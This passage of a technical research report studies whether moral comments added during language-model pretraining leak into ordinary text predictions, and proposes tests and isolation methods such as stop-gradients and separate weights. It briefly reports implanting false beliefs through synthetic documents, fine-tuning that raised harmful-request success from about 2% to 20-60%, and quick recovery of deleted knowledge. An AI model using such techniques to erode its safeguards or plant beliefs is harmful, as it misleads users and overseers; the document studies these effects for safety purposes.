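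which is 150 times the 0.002 nats in the example above. The floor can be much lower when runs separate late. Liu and colleagues continued training a finished OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights and perturbed it along the way. After 1,000 steps the divergence was only 0.0008 nats, with different top choices at 2.3% of positions. A developer who adds comments late, and branches both models from one checkpoint, could therefore detect much smaller shifts. Both branches should also receive the same ordinary text in the same order. In a related experiment on that model, a change of batches produced 8.7% disagreement, against at most 1.9% for a single perturbation.

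Seeds also change answers to test questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four options, this means two runs would give different answers roughly 38% of the time. Chance differences between runs could therefore plausibly explain why exactly one of Throughout and Vanilla was right on about 35% of the ConstitutionEval questions before post-training. However, the PolyPythias models are smaller than these two, and larger models may agree more.

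Averaging over runs lowers the floor. For small differences, the divergence is about half the average squared difference in log-probability:

KL ≈ ½ Σ_v p(v) × (difference in log p(v))²

Leakage pushes a given prediction the same way in every run, while chance differences vary in sign. Averaging the log-probabilities of n runs in each condition divides the chance part of the divergence by n and leaves the leakage. With five runs per condition, a floor of 0.3 nats falls to 0.06, which is still thirty times 0.002. Overall divergence can therefore find large shifts. To find small ones, an experimenter has to specify in advance which predictions should move and in which direction, so that chance differences can cancel over many questions.

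### The smallest effect a few runs can detect

Suppose that a test score has a standard deviation of σ between runs and that there are n runs in each of two conditions. The smallest difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 σ √(2/n)

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report values of σ in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models, each with 7 billion weights, on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The table applies the formula to three of their tests, in percentage points.

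| Test | σ between runs | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: factual recall | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge: school science | 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a continuation | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

These figures assume σ is already known. An experimenter who has to estimate it from the same three runs per condition needs an effect about a third larger.

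Average loss is too noisy to reveal the smallest effects. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs in the loss of a model with 300 million weights, and nearly as much when only the initial weights or only the data order changed. With that much variation, five runs per condition could detect a difference of about 0.015 nats. If reflections took up model capacity in proportion to their share of the tokens, the text loss would rise by about 0.0005 nats, and detecting that would take some 4,200 runs per condition. Longer training on more data probably reduces the variation, but the standard deviation would have to be about thirty times smaller for five runs to be enough.

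Matching runs in pairs helps more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares two training recipes at 3 billion weights, with three seeds each. The baseline's average score varied by up to 0.5 points across seeds, but the gain from the new recipe was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The standard deviation of the gain was about a third of what it would have been if the two recipes' scores had varied independently. Three seeds are few, but the result is a reason to pair each annotated run with an unannotated one that uses the same seed and data order.

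Another way to reduce noise is to score the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. Madaan and colleagues recommend this because it raises the ratio of the average score to its variation between runs. On ARC-Challenge the ratio rises from 46 to 382, but much of that increase comes from including the score a model would get by guessing. With that score subtracted, the ratio rises only from about 17 to 26, and on HellaSwag it falls by about 40%. Probabilities are still worth recording because they can reveal a shift too small to change any answer.

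Reported error bars usually leave out the variation between runs. The fine-tuning study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. In Madaan and colleagues' pretraining runs, it ranged from 0.4 times the sampling error on one test to 1.6 times on another. No single correction would work for every test, so experimenters have to measure the variation between runs.

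Two methods estimate the noise between runs with less compute than repeating a whole run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeats only the last tenth of a run, three times on different data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across these repeats, though TruthfulQA scores ranged from 34.7 to 35.5. Both methods probably understate the noise for comments that are present from the start of training, because all the checkpoints share the early phase, when runs diverge most easily.

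Two of the ten largest models in PolyPythias had training loss spikes and unusual test scores. With only three full runs per condition, one such run could create an apparent leak or hide a real one. The experimenter should decide before training what kind of loss spike disqualifies a run, and apply that rule before looking at any measure of leakage.

### Comments with the opposite values

A difference well above the noise floor may still have a cause other than values. Training on comments also adds more text, which may carry information from the model that wrote it. To separate these causes, a developer could train models on different comments about the same documents. The comments below are invented examples for the report on fighters near Vitez.

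| Condition | Comment on the report | What a difference from the constitution's comments would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Rockets this powerful put people's safety at risk. | |
| Opposite values | Rockets this powerful are welcome, because strength matters more than safety. | The effect of the values |
| Neutral | The fighters have brought powerful rockets. | The effect of making any judgement |
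| Shuffled | A comment written for another document | The effect of judging this particular document |
| None | | The combined effect of the comments |

Neutral controls are established practice, and Minder and colleagues trained a small model on summaries for this purpose. The opposite-value condition is new for hidden comments. It allows a simple calculation:

effect of the values = (constitution − opposite) / 2

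shared effect = (constitution + opposite) / 2 − none

Suppose the twin without comments predicts violence in 30% of unfinished war reports, the model with the constitution's comments in 36%, and the model with the opposite comments in 32%. The two models with comments average 34%, so the shared effect of the comments is 4 points and the effect of the values is 2. Most of the six-point rise comes from training on many remarks about danger, whichever side they take. Someone who compared the constitution model only with the twin would attribute the whole rise to the constitution's values.

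The contrast is also more sensitive. If the two sets of comments push in opposite directions, the gap between them is twice the effect of the values, so the same number of runs can detect an effect half as large.

Real values may not have such clear opposites. Comments that approve of deceit or cruelty are rarer in ordinary text than comments that condemn them, and work on emergent misalignment suggests that learning to write approving comments could change a model in many other ways. Milder pairs, such as caution and boldness or loyalty and impartiality, would be safer and easier to interpret. One generator should write both versions of each comment together from the same prefix, with the same factual content and similar length. Minder and colleagues already did this for first-person and third-person comments.

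Shuffling has a different flaw. A comment about rockets is hard to predict when it appears in a recipe, so its loss stays higher and its gradients are noisier. This alone may make a model trained on shuffled comments differ from the others.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing for a laboratory. Minder and colleagues used 790 GPU-hours for each run of the 1.7-billion-weight model and 2,631 to write comments for the 10 million documents it draws on. Five conditions with five runs each, plus two new sets of comments, would take about 25,000 GPU-hours, roughly as much as four runs of their 3-billion-weight model. Testing only the small model would be risky, however, because the comments barely helped with moral dilemmas at that size.

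### Facts that are unwelcome

Experimenters should fix the main test and its expected direction in advance, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when there is no leakage. A good candidate is a set of factual questions whose true answers are morally unwelcome. For example, Fritz Haber, who directed Germany's first large chlorine attack, later received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Shiro Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit, received immunity from the United States. A model that has learned to predict just outcomes might give such facts too little probability.

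The model completes a plain sentence, without the marker, and the score is

preference for the truth = log p(true answer) − log p(comfortable false answer)

Half of the questions should have a comfortable true answer, such as "yes" to whether a court convicted a notorious criminal. A general loss of knowledge would lower the score on both halves. A pull toward morally comfortable answers would lower it mainly on the half with unwelcome answers, and might raise it on the other half, so comparisons between models should use the gap between the two scores.

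Very famous facts make poor questions, because both models may be too certain of them to show a shift. Researchers should use a separate unannotated run, not the twin, to find questions that a model gets right with moderate confidence. Some of the twin's correct answers would be lucky, so selecting questions by them would make any other model seem to have forgotten those facts. Asking the questions again after the marker would show whether the assistant gives comforting answers that the model doesn't give in ordinary text.

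### Forecasts of punishment

Predictive leakage calls for events whose outcome the models can't have read about. The experimenter could collect reports of alleged wrongdoing that appeared after the newest training document, cut each one off before the outcome, and compare the total probability of phrases meaning that the accused was punished with that of phrases meaning the opposite. Once the cases are resolved, two standard measures apply:

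bias = average forecast − share of cases that ended in punishment

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0

The difference between two models' average forecasts shows whether their expectations have shifted, and the outcomes show whether the shift made them more accurate.

Sorting cases by outcome can make an unbiased forecaster look badly wrong in both groups. If 40% of cases end in punishment and a forecaster that can't tell them apart gives each a 40% chance, its forecasts are 60 points too low for the punished cases and 40 points too high for the others. Comparing an annotated model with its twin within each group is still informative. Suppose the twin gives punishment an average probability of 50% in cases that ended in punishment and 30% in the rest. An annotated model with averages of 58% and 38% rates punishment as more likely regardless of outcome.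 One with 58% and 22% distinguishes the cases better, which is a kind of leakage a developer might welcome.

Models with 3 billion weights forecast poorly, so finding no difference between the two models might just mean that neither used the details of the case. Forecasts about weather or sport would serve as a check, since moral comments should barely affect them. Asking each model for the chance of acquittal as well as conviction would show whether its stated probabilities are still consistent.

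### What bad characters do next

Researchers could also test for leakage with fiction, where the model can't look up the answer. For example, a story might introduce a treasurer who has been stealing from a charity and stop as an auditor arrives. When continuing the story, a model with predictive leakage might have the treasurer confess too readily, while a model with only tonal leakage would let the theft continue but have the narrator condemn it.

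One can tell the two apart by comparing four endings of similar length, in which the treasurer either confesses or hides the money and the narrator is either neutral or reproachful.

event preference = average over both tones of [log p(confesses) − log p(hides the money)]

tone preference = average over both events of [log p(reproachful) − log p(neutral)]

If training on comments changes only which tone a model prefers, its expectations about how people behave stay the same. Some of the endings should come from real novels that neither model has trained on, because otherwise there is no way to tell which model is closer to how authors write.

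Four fixed endings cover few of the ways a story can go, so the models should also write their own endings. Graders who don't know which model wrote a passage could record what the character did and, separately, how the narrator judged it. If the grader is a language model, its own values may lead it to mistakenly grade a neutral passage as critical, so people should check a sample of its grades.

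### Invented science and disapproving comments

All the tests so far compare whole models. An experiment with invented facts can vary the comments on each fact within one model. Minder and colleagues planned something similar with their canary documents, but they describe varying only the share of documents with reflections, not the attitude the reflections express, which matters most for testing whether disapproval lowers belief.

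A fuller design would plant a few dozen invented findings, each in the same number of documents, and randomly assign each finding to one of four conditions: no comment, a neutral comment, a comment expressing doubt about the finding, or a comment that accepts the finding but expresses moral disapproval of the research. The text of the documents would be the same in every condition. The model may reasonably treat expressed doubt as evidence and believe those findings less. But if moral disapproval alone lowers its belief in a finding, the value annotations have changed its factual beliefs.

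Some findings will be easier to believe than others. If belief has a standard deviation of 20 points across findings, and 48 findings are split into 12 per condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is 20 × √(2/12), or about 8 points. Rotating the conditions across training runs, so that every finding appears once in each condition, would remove most of that variation because each finding could be compared with itself.

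An established way to measure a model's belief comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether the model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it defends the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent the fact as they represent true statements. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven. Models often came to believe plausible falsehoods deeply, but their belief in blatant ones, such as a wrong law of gravity, was brittle. This suggests choosing plausible findings, since a model's belief in them could rise or fall.

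Two further variations would help identify how leakage happens. First, the finding could appear before or after the comment, since the comment's loss can directly affect how the model encodes the finding only when the finding comes first. Second, the documents could come from two invented journals, with comments expressing doubt attached to articles from only one of them. If the model then assigns lower probability to claims in that journal's uncommented articles, it has learned to treat the journal as unreliable.

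The most likely reason for a misleading null result is that the model never learned the findings. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each fact and fine-tuned a model that was already trained, whereas a full run of the larger annotated model contains only about 28,000 canaries across all conditions. The experimenter should therefore first confirm that the model believes the findings that have no comments. The number of documents should also be equal across conditions. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models resisted pressure less well when they had learned a false fact from documents that followed a tag stating it. But those models had 200 to 500 documents per fact, against 10,000 in the ordinary condition, so the tag may not be the cause.

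### Varying the number of comments

If comments cause a shift, more comments should usually cause a larger one. A developer could train four models, with comments on none, a quarter, half and all of the chosen documents, leave the documents themselves unchanged, and plot each measure against the share of documents with comments. A steady trend across four models is harder to attribute to one unlucky training run than a difference between two models.

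The curve need not be a straight line. For small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in log-probability, so the signed scores from the targeted tests are better suited to a linear fit. Leakage may also rise quickly and then level off. In the two-weight example, comments with a tenth of the weight still caused more than half of the peak overshoot. Leakage could therefore look flat across the nonzero doses, so ruling it out requires a comparison with the zero dose.

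Timing matters too, because comments can help text prediction at first and hurt it later. The published checkpoints would allow measurements throughout training.

### Tracing a shift to particular comments

Data attribution estimates which training examples produced a given prediction. In the version that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, the influence of a comment c on a prediction z is

influence ≈ Σ_k η_k ∇loss(c) · ∇loss(z)

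where the sum runs over saved checkpoints, η_k is the learning rate at checkpoint k, and both gradients use the weights saved there. This is the dot product behind the gradient cosine, multiplied by the learning rate and added up over training. A positive total suggests that training on the comment made the prediction more likely.

If an annotated model gives too much probability to an attack at the end of a news report, an experimenter could compute this score for a sample of comments about violence. The documents around those comments need separate scores, because the model may well have learned more about attacks from a war report than from the comment inserted into it.

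The method ignores AdamW's separate step size for each parameter, and outsiders can't correct for this without the optimiser's state. It also favours examples that share vocabulary with the prediction. With 51 million comments, each one's influence may be tiny even when their total is large, so a list of the most influential comments could look like noise. The convincing check is to retrain the model without the highest-scoring comments and see whether the shift disappears.

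Probes can test whether training on comments changed how the model encodes ordinary text. The experimenter takes documents that neither the annotated model nor its twin has trained on, has the original generator write a comment on each, and notes which article of the constitution the comment cites. A probe then predicts that article from the model's hidden states on the plain prefix. If the probe is more accurate with annotated models than with their twins, the annotated models probably compute part of the comment while processing the text.

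Each model needs its own probe, because different runs represent the same information in different ways. Probe results may vary less between seeds than answers do, since van der Wal and colleagues found that probes for grammar, sentiment and topic gave similar results across seeds. To check whether the model uses the information when it continues the text, the experimenter could remove the direction the probe found and measure whether the model then diverges less from its twin.

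### What each test would detect

| Test | Status | Route or kind of leakage detected | What a null result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between twin models | Established measure | Any route through the weights, including the optimiser | No large, widespread shift. Small or rare shifts could lie below the noise floor. |
| Opposite-value comments | Proposed | The influence of the values, apart from that of extra text | The two sets of values don't pull predictions apart. Both could still shift them the same way. |
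| Unwelcome facts | Proposed | Factual leakage through features that morality and facts share | No moral pull on the facts tested. Less familiar facts could still be affected. |
| Forecasts of punishment | Proposed | Predictive leakage about real events | Expectations of justice are unchanged, or the models are too weak to use the details of a case. |
| Endings for bad characters | Proposed | Predictive and tonal leakage, measured separately | The chosen endings are as likely as before. Other parts of a story could differ. |
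| Invented findings with varied comments | Belief tests established, varied attitudes proposed | Comments used as evidence about a fact or its source | Comments don't change belief, provided that the model believes the findings without comments. |
| Varying the number of comments | Established method | Whether a shift depends on the comments | No trend over the doses tested. The effect could already have levelled off at the lowest. |
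| Data attribution | Established method | Gradients from particular comments | No comment stands out. Many small influences could still add up. |
| Probes on the prefix | Established method | Changes in how the model encodes text | A simple probe finds no extra moral information. The model could store it in a form the probe can't read. |

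## How leakage could be bounded or reduced

Tests show how far comments have shifted a model's predictions on particular documents. A developer who relies on the model's forecasts might also want an upper bound on the shift, which can come from measurements or, in principle, from the mathematics of training. The developer could also redesign training so that comments can't affect predictions of ordinary text, though this might remove some of the benefit of annotating early.

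### From a measured divergence to a limit on predictions

Suppose that tests on ordinary text leave a developer 95% confident that the average KL divergence between an annotated model and its twin is at most 0.002 nats per token. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on probabilities:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities two models assign to any event. Here its average over the tested positions is at most √0.001, or about 0.032, so the two models' probabilities for any next token, or any set of next tokens, differ by at most 3.2 percentage points on average.

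The limit is much weaker for a whole passage, because the divergences of its tokens add up.

| Length of passage | Total divergence in nats | Largest possible shift in an event's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.002 | 3 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.1 | 22 points |
| 500 tokens | 1 | 71 points |
| 1,000 tokens | 2 | 100 points, so no limit |

For example, the twin might give a 10% chance that the next 500 tokens of a war report describe a massacre. The annotated model could give it a 76% chance without the total divergence exceeding 1 nat. This could happen if nearly all the divergence fell on the few words that decide the outcome. The sum is also exact only for passages the twin generated, so measurements on human documents don't strictly give the limit for a passage.

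The divergence also includes chance differences between runs. Finished runs with different seeds diverge by 0.3 nats per token, which already puts the limit for a single token at 39 percentage points, and after seven tokens the bound no longer sets any limit. A useful bound of this kind therefore needs models that share most of their training, or averages over many runs.

Getting a firm confidence limit is harder for KL divergence than for total variation. KL divergence has no maximum, so one rare, badly affected word that the sample missed could raise the true average a great deal. Total variation never exceeds 1, and a developer who has both models can compute it directly at each token. After averaging it within each of n randomly chosen documents, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

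true average ≤ measured average + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 documents, the margin is 1.2 points.

These limits apply only to text from the same source as the test documents. If war reports make up 1% of the tested tokens, an overall average of 0.002 nats allows an average of 0.2 nats on war reports, which allows a shift of 32 points. There is no limit for kinds of documents missing from the test.

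### What the mathematics of training can guarantee

A bound could instead come from the training process, without testing any documents. Let β be the greatest curvature of the text loss in any direction. A plain step of size η on the annotation loss then changes the text loss by at most

−η (g_text · g_annotation) + ½ β η² |g_annotation|²

This works well for one step. In the earlier two-weight example with a curvature of 10 in every direction, it gives the exact change.

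Over a full run, the annotated model and its twin drift apart, and their text gradients can then differ by up to β times the distance d between their weights. If no annotation gradient is longer than G, then

distance after the next step ≤ (1 + ηβ) d + ηG

and the distance after T steps is at most (G/β)[(1 + ηβ)^T − 1]. With the example's values of η = 0.01, β = 10 and G = 5, this limit is 0.8 after 10 steps and about 6,900 after 100. By themselves, a hundred annotation steps could move the weights by at most 5. After the 254,313 steps of the larger annotated run, the limit would have more than 10,000 digits.

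The formula is loose because it assumes that every text step pushes the models apart as fast as the curvature allows. Text training can also pull them back together, as it does in the toy model where leakage disappears at the optimum. But a developer can't rely on that in a large network, because Kwok and colleagues found that tiny early differences between runs grow.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee for a whole run. The developer clips the gradient of each training example and adds random noise, so that the finished weights barely depend on any one example. If each comment counts as an example, the guarantee is

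P(outcome with the comment) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

for every possible outcome of training, apart from a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, a single odd comment about daratumumab could make any outcome at most 10.5% likelier.

For k comments, the exponent becomes kε. With 51 million comments the factor is about e^5,100,000, which is too large to rule anything out. Limiting the effect of all the comments together to 10.5% would take an ε of about two billionths, and the noise would drown out the comments. The guarantee also covers everything the weights do, including the assistant's answers after the marker, so a model that met it would have learned almost nothing of the persona the comments were meant to teach.

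### Stopping the comment's gradient at the prefix

A more promising approach is to cut the routes themselves. As in myopic training, a developer can cut the path through the prefix by applying a stop-gradient to the prefix's keys and values wherever comment tokens attend to them. A stop-gradient passes numbers forward unchanged but treats them as constants when training computes gradients.

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) attach a small network that controls a robot's movements to a larger model that processes images and text. The small network has its own weights and reads the larger model's keys and values through a stop-gradient. *FineART* (2026) proves that if the stop-gradient applies at every layer, the movement loss gives the larger model a gradient of exactly zero. The stop-gradient does not change the outputs for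 any given weights.

*Wiring Matters* (2026) shows that an auxiliary loss can harm a model if its gradient reaches the main network. A robot-control model scored about 93% on average with no auxiliary loss, 85.5% with an auxiliary loss whose gradient reached the main network, and 96.2% when a stop-gradient blocked that gradient. The unblocked gradient made the model worse at following instructions, but its score stayed at 100% on tasks that only required finding and reaching a unique object.

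That is a warning about auxiliary losses, but the robot models received gradients from parts added after their main training. Driess and colleagues also found that mixing in ordinary image and text data could restore instruction following without a stop-gradient. Annotated language models train on ordinary text throughout, so they may already be largely protected in the same way.

In the models that Minder and colleagues trained, a stop-gradient would block leakage through the prefix but not through the shared weights or the optimiser, and the prefix may not be the main route. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, Wu and colleagues found that the gradient from each position's own prediction was consistently larger than the gradient from later predictions, although they measured this on ordinary text. A stop-gradient should add almost no compute. Driess and colleagues report about 20%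 more training compute, but the increase comes from training two kinds of output.

### Separate weights for comments

Leakage into unmarked text falls to zero if comments also have their own weights. The simplest way is to finish training a text model, freeze it, and train a small add-on that is active only during comments. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, add a correction Δ to the matrices W that produce queries, keys and values, but only from a chosen token onwards:

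before that token: xW

from that token on: x(W + Δ)

Every internal state before the correction switches on is provably identical to the original model's. In an annotated document, the correction would switch on at the marker and off at the end of the comment. The mask already hides the comment from the continuation, so predictions for the main text would be exactly those of the frozen model.

Corrections of rank 32, the highest rank in Greenewald and colleagues' experiments, would add only about 13 million weights to the 3-billion-weight model, or 0.4%. Accuracy need not fall much either. Greenewald and colleagues compared their method with ordinary LoRA, which can also change how the model encodes earlier text, on seven tasks and four models. The median difference was zero and the average was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA, though results on single tasks sometimes differed by tens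 of points in either direction.

Some of Greenewald and colleagues' other tasks resemble commenting, because the model has to judge the text before it. The restricted add-on did at least as well overall as ordinary LoRA at deciding whether a set of documents could answer a question, but it was less accurate at detecting jailbreaks (92.5% against 94.3%). It sometimes needed a higher rank, which they attribute to the fact that it cannot adapt the encoding of earlier text to the task.

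A frozen model's encodings won't suit every task. Driess and colleagues' robots failed with a frozen model, which had seen no robot data in pretraining. Moral comment is closer to what a text model has already learned, since Yu and colleagues found moral features in models pretrained on ordinary text.

A developer could train the comment weights alongside the text model from the first step, with a stop-gradient between them. The text model would then match its twin if comments also had their own embeddings and output table, the developer clipped the two gradients separately, and the computer added numbers in the same order in both runs. The order matters because a rounding difference early in training can grow.

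In a mixture-of-experts model, giving comments their own experts is not enough to prevent leakage. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves that an expert gets exactly zero gradient from data whose tokens never activate it. But the prefix of an annotated document does activate the text experts, so a comment's loss can reach them through the prefix unless a stop-gradient blocks it. All tokens also share the attention weights.

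Separate weights protect only text without the marker, so the comment weights could still distort the assistant's answers.

### Confining comments to part of the network

Instead of adding weights, a developer can reserve some of the existing ones. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by chosen factors α as they flow backwards. For a value v that feeds into later values u,

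routed gradient at v = Σ_u α_(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks its connection. The α values can differ from token to token, so training on comments could update only a few reserved neurons.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one dimension of the hidden state in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those tokens there. This effect, which they call absorption, helps a developer who wants to delete a whole subject. If neurons were reserved for value annotations, however, they might absorb moral features that the model also uses to predict opinion columns.

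Routing controls where the model stores what it learns from comments, but it leaves the forward pass unchanged, so ordinary text still runs through the reserved neurons. A training step on a comment can therefore immediately change the model's predictions on ordinary text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, partly address leakage with selective gradient masking. They reserve 64 feed-forward units and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. Data about a chosen subject updates only those weights. For part of the remaining data, they switch the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them. After training, they delete the reserved weights, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

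They also measured how much leaked by training a small model on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million of the Spanish tokens left unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the second number divided by the first, here 0.7%. In their model with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights.

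A developer could measure leakage from comments in the same unit, as the number of unprotected comments that would cause the same shift as all the protected ones. At 1% leakage, 51 million protected comments would have the effect of about half a million unprotected ones.

The Spanish figures don't predict that result, though, because they describe data that escaped labelling, whereas a developer knows exactly which tokens are comments. But moral comment is probably harder to separate from moral prose than Spanish is from English. Both languages also updated the embeddings in the Spanish experiment, and comments could leak by the same route.

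In a larger experiment on Wikipedia by Shilov and colleagues, masking reduced compute efficiency by 5% to 6%. Training with comments would also need a separate gradient calculation for the fifth of windows that contain them, because each comment shares a window with its document. If the developer switches off the reserved weights for all main text and gives comments their own embeddings, the design becomes equivalent to separate weights, and leakage into unmarked text is zero.

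### Protecting chosen losses

Orthogonal projection keeps all the weights shared and edits the comment's gradient instead. Sun and colleagues compute the gradients of a few reference losses, turn them into perpendicular vectors u of length one, and subtract the overlap:

edited gradient = g − Σ_k (g · u_k) u_k

To first order, a small step along the edited gradient leaves every reference loss unchanged. For comments, the reference losses could be measured on war reports or medical articles. Sun and colleagues used one reference for helpfulness and one for truthfulness when they safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

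| Test | Before safety training | After, without projection | After, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| IFEval: following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| MMLU: academic knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| AdvGLUE: deliberately altered text | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |

Projection preserved most abilities close to its references but had almost no effect on the last test. The choice of reference mattered in preference training too, where SimpleQA scores were 1.9% with only a helpfulness reference and 3.2% with only a truthfulness reference. The references also become outdated as the weights change. A model scored 1.5% with fixed references and 3.4% when Sun and colleagues refreshed them every five steps. In the supervised runs, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

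Predictions for particular tokens can still shift without changing the protected loss, and AdamW can bring back some of the overlap when it rescales the edited gradient. More reference gradients would help, but each one takes about 6 gigabytes for a 3-billion-weight model at two bytes per number, so a hundred would take about 600 gigabytes. Projection also removes overlap that would have improved text prediction.

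### A penalty for drifting from the twin

A developer who has already trained an unannotated twin can penalise the annotated model for predicting ordinary text differently:

total loss = text loss + annotation loss + λ × KL(twin ‖ annotated model)

The penalty acts on the combined effect of all the routes, including those through the optimiser, rather than closing any one of them. But it is a soft constraint, as Sun and colleagues point out about KL penalties in general. In the earlier one-weight example, leakage settled at 0.09. Adding a penalty of strength λ for moving the weight away from the value that best fits the text lowers leakage to 0.1/(1.1 + λ), which is 0.048 for λ = 1 and 0.009 for λ = 10, but never zero.

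The penalty also applies only to text in the training batches, and it allows large shifts on rare tokens. It would discourage leakage that makes predictions more accurate and push the model to copy the twin's mistakes.

Using a twin requires the most compute of the options here. Minder and colleagues used 6,300 GPU-hours for a full run of their larger model. The twin would need its own run and would then have to process every batch of the annotated run, which adds roughly a third to that run's compute. The total is about 14,700 GPU-hours. In return, the developer gets a model that can share internal features freely, as long as its text predictions stay close to the twin's.

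### Whether early annotation needs the sharing

That freedom matters if early annotation helps because of the sharing that stricter designs remove. The main evidence is the difference between the Throughout and Late models, which trained on the same reflections. At the larger size, Throughout chose the misaligned option in moral dilemmas about 19 points less often and scored about 14 points higher on the hardest questions about the constitution. Comment weights added to a finished text model would also come late, so they might miss most of that benefit.

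However, Late shared all its weights between comments and text, so a lack of sharing can't explain why it did worse. The timing or the falling learning rate might explain it. Researchers could train separate comment weights from the first step, on the same schedule as Throughout.

The variant with no loss on harmful documents scored close to Vanilla, but this also supports the objection less than it seems to. That variant never learned to predict the harmful text, whereas isolated comment weights would use the encodings of a text model that had. The result suggests that comments need good encodings, but not that the comments themselves have to shape them.

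Most of Throughout's lead over Vanilla on the dilemmas also appeared only after post-training, when the model responds as the assistant. Isolated comment weights would be active then. Shared training may still build features in the text model that have little effect until post-training uses them. On balance, the evidence gives developers good reason to try isolating the comment weights from the start of training, but less reason to expect much from adding them at the end.

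An experiment with four versions of the recipe could settle the question. Each would train on comments from the start.

| | Comment's gradient reaches the prefix | Stop-gradient at the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Comments share the text's weights | The existing recipe | Comments can't directly train the prefix's encoding |
| Comments have their own weights | Comments affect the text only through the prefix | No leakage into unmarked text |

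If the bottom-right version keeps the advantage over Vanilla, the benefit doesn't depend on leakage. If only the left-hand versions keep it, comments work by changing how the model encodes documents. If only the top two versions keep it, the benefit requires comments and text to share weights. A fifth model, with separate comment weights trained on top of a finished text model, would show how much the timing of comment training matters.

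The comment weights should be a full-size copy, so that a lack of capacity can't explain a poor result. All the models should have 3 billion weights, the size at which the dilemmas showed a clear benefit, and receive the same post-training. The three new versions in the table would take at least 19,000 GPU-hours with one run each.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes a tool that could help explain the results. It swaps the keys and values of earlier tokens between a model and its fine-tuned version and changes nothing else. If the swap changed the assistant's choices, those choices would depend partly on how the model encodes the question. The tool would work for a model before and after post-training, but probably not for two separate pretraining runs such as Throughout and Vanilla.

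### How post-training can reopen the routes

Post-training normally updates every weight. Minder and colleagues' version computes loss only on the assistant's answers, but the gradients also flow back through the encoding of the user's message. If a developer isolates comments during pretraining and then post-trains this way, answers full of references to the constitution will train the text weights directly. The developer could freeze the text weights and post-train only the comment weights, though this might attach the persona less firmly to the assistant.

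Later training on seemingly unrelated content can alter a model's behaviour. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

Fine-tuning can also restore what a model lost when its reserved weights were deleted. After Shilov and colleagues removed a model's biology weights, it recovered its biology knowledge in 350 steps of fine-tuning, about as many as a model that had never trained on biology articles. A model treated with a common unlearning method needed only 50 steps.

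A bound from before post-training is therefore weak evidence about the finished assistant, and the developer has to measure again. With separate weights, the developer can also keep the frozen text model and switch the comment weights off whenever someone wants a forecast. The assistant could then explain a forecast that its own values had not influenced. The switch would be quick, because Greenewald and colleagues' method lets both versions use the same key-value cache for the question.
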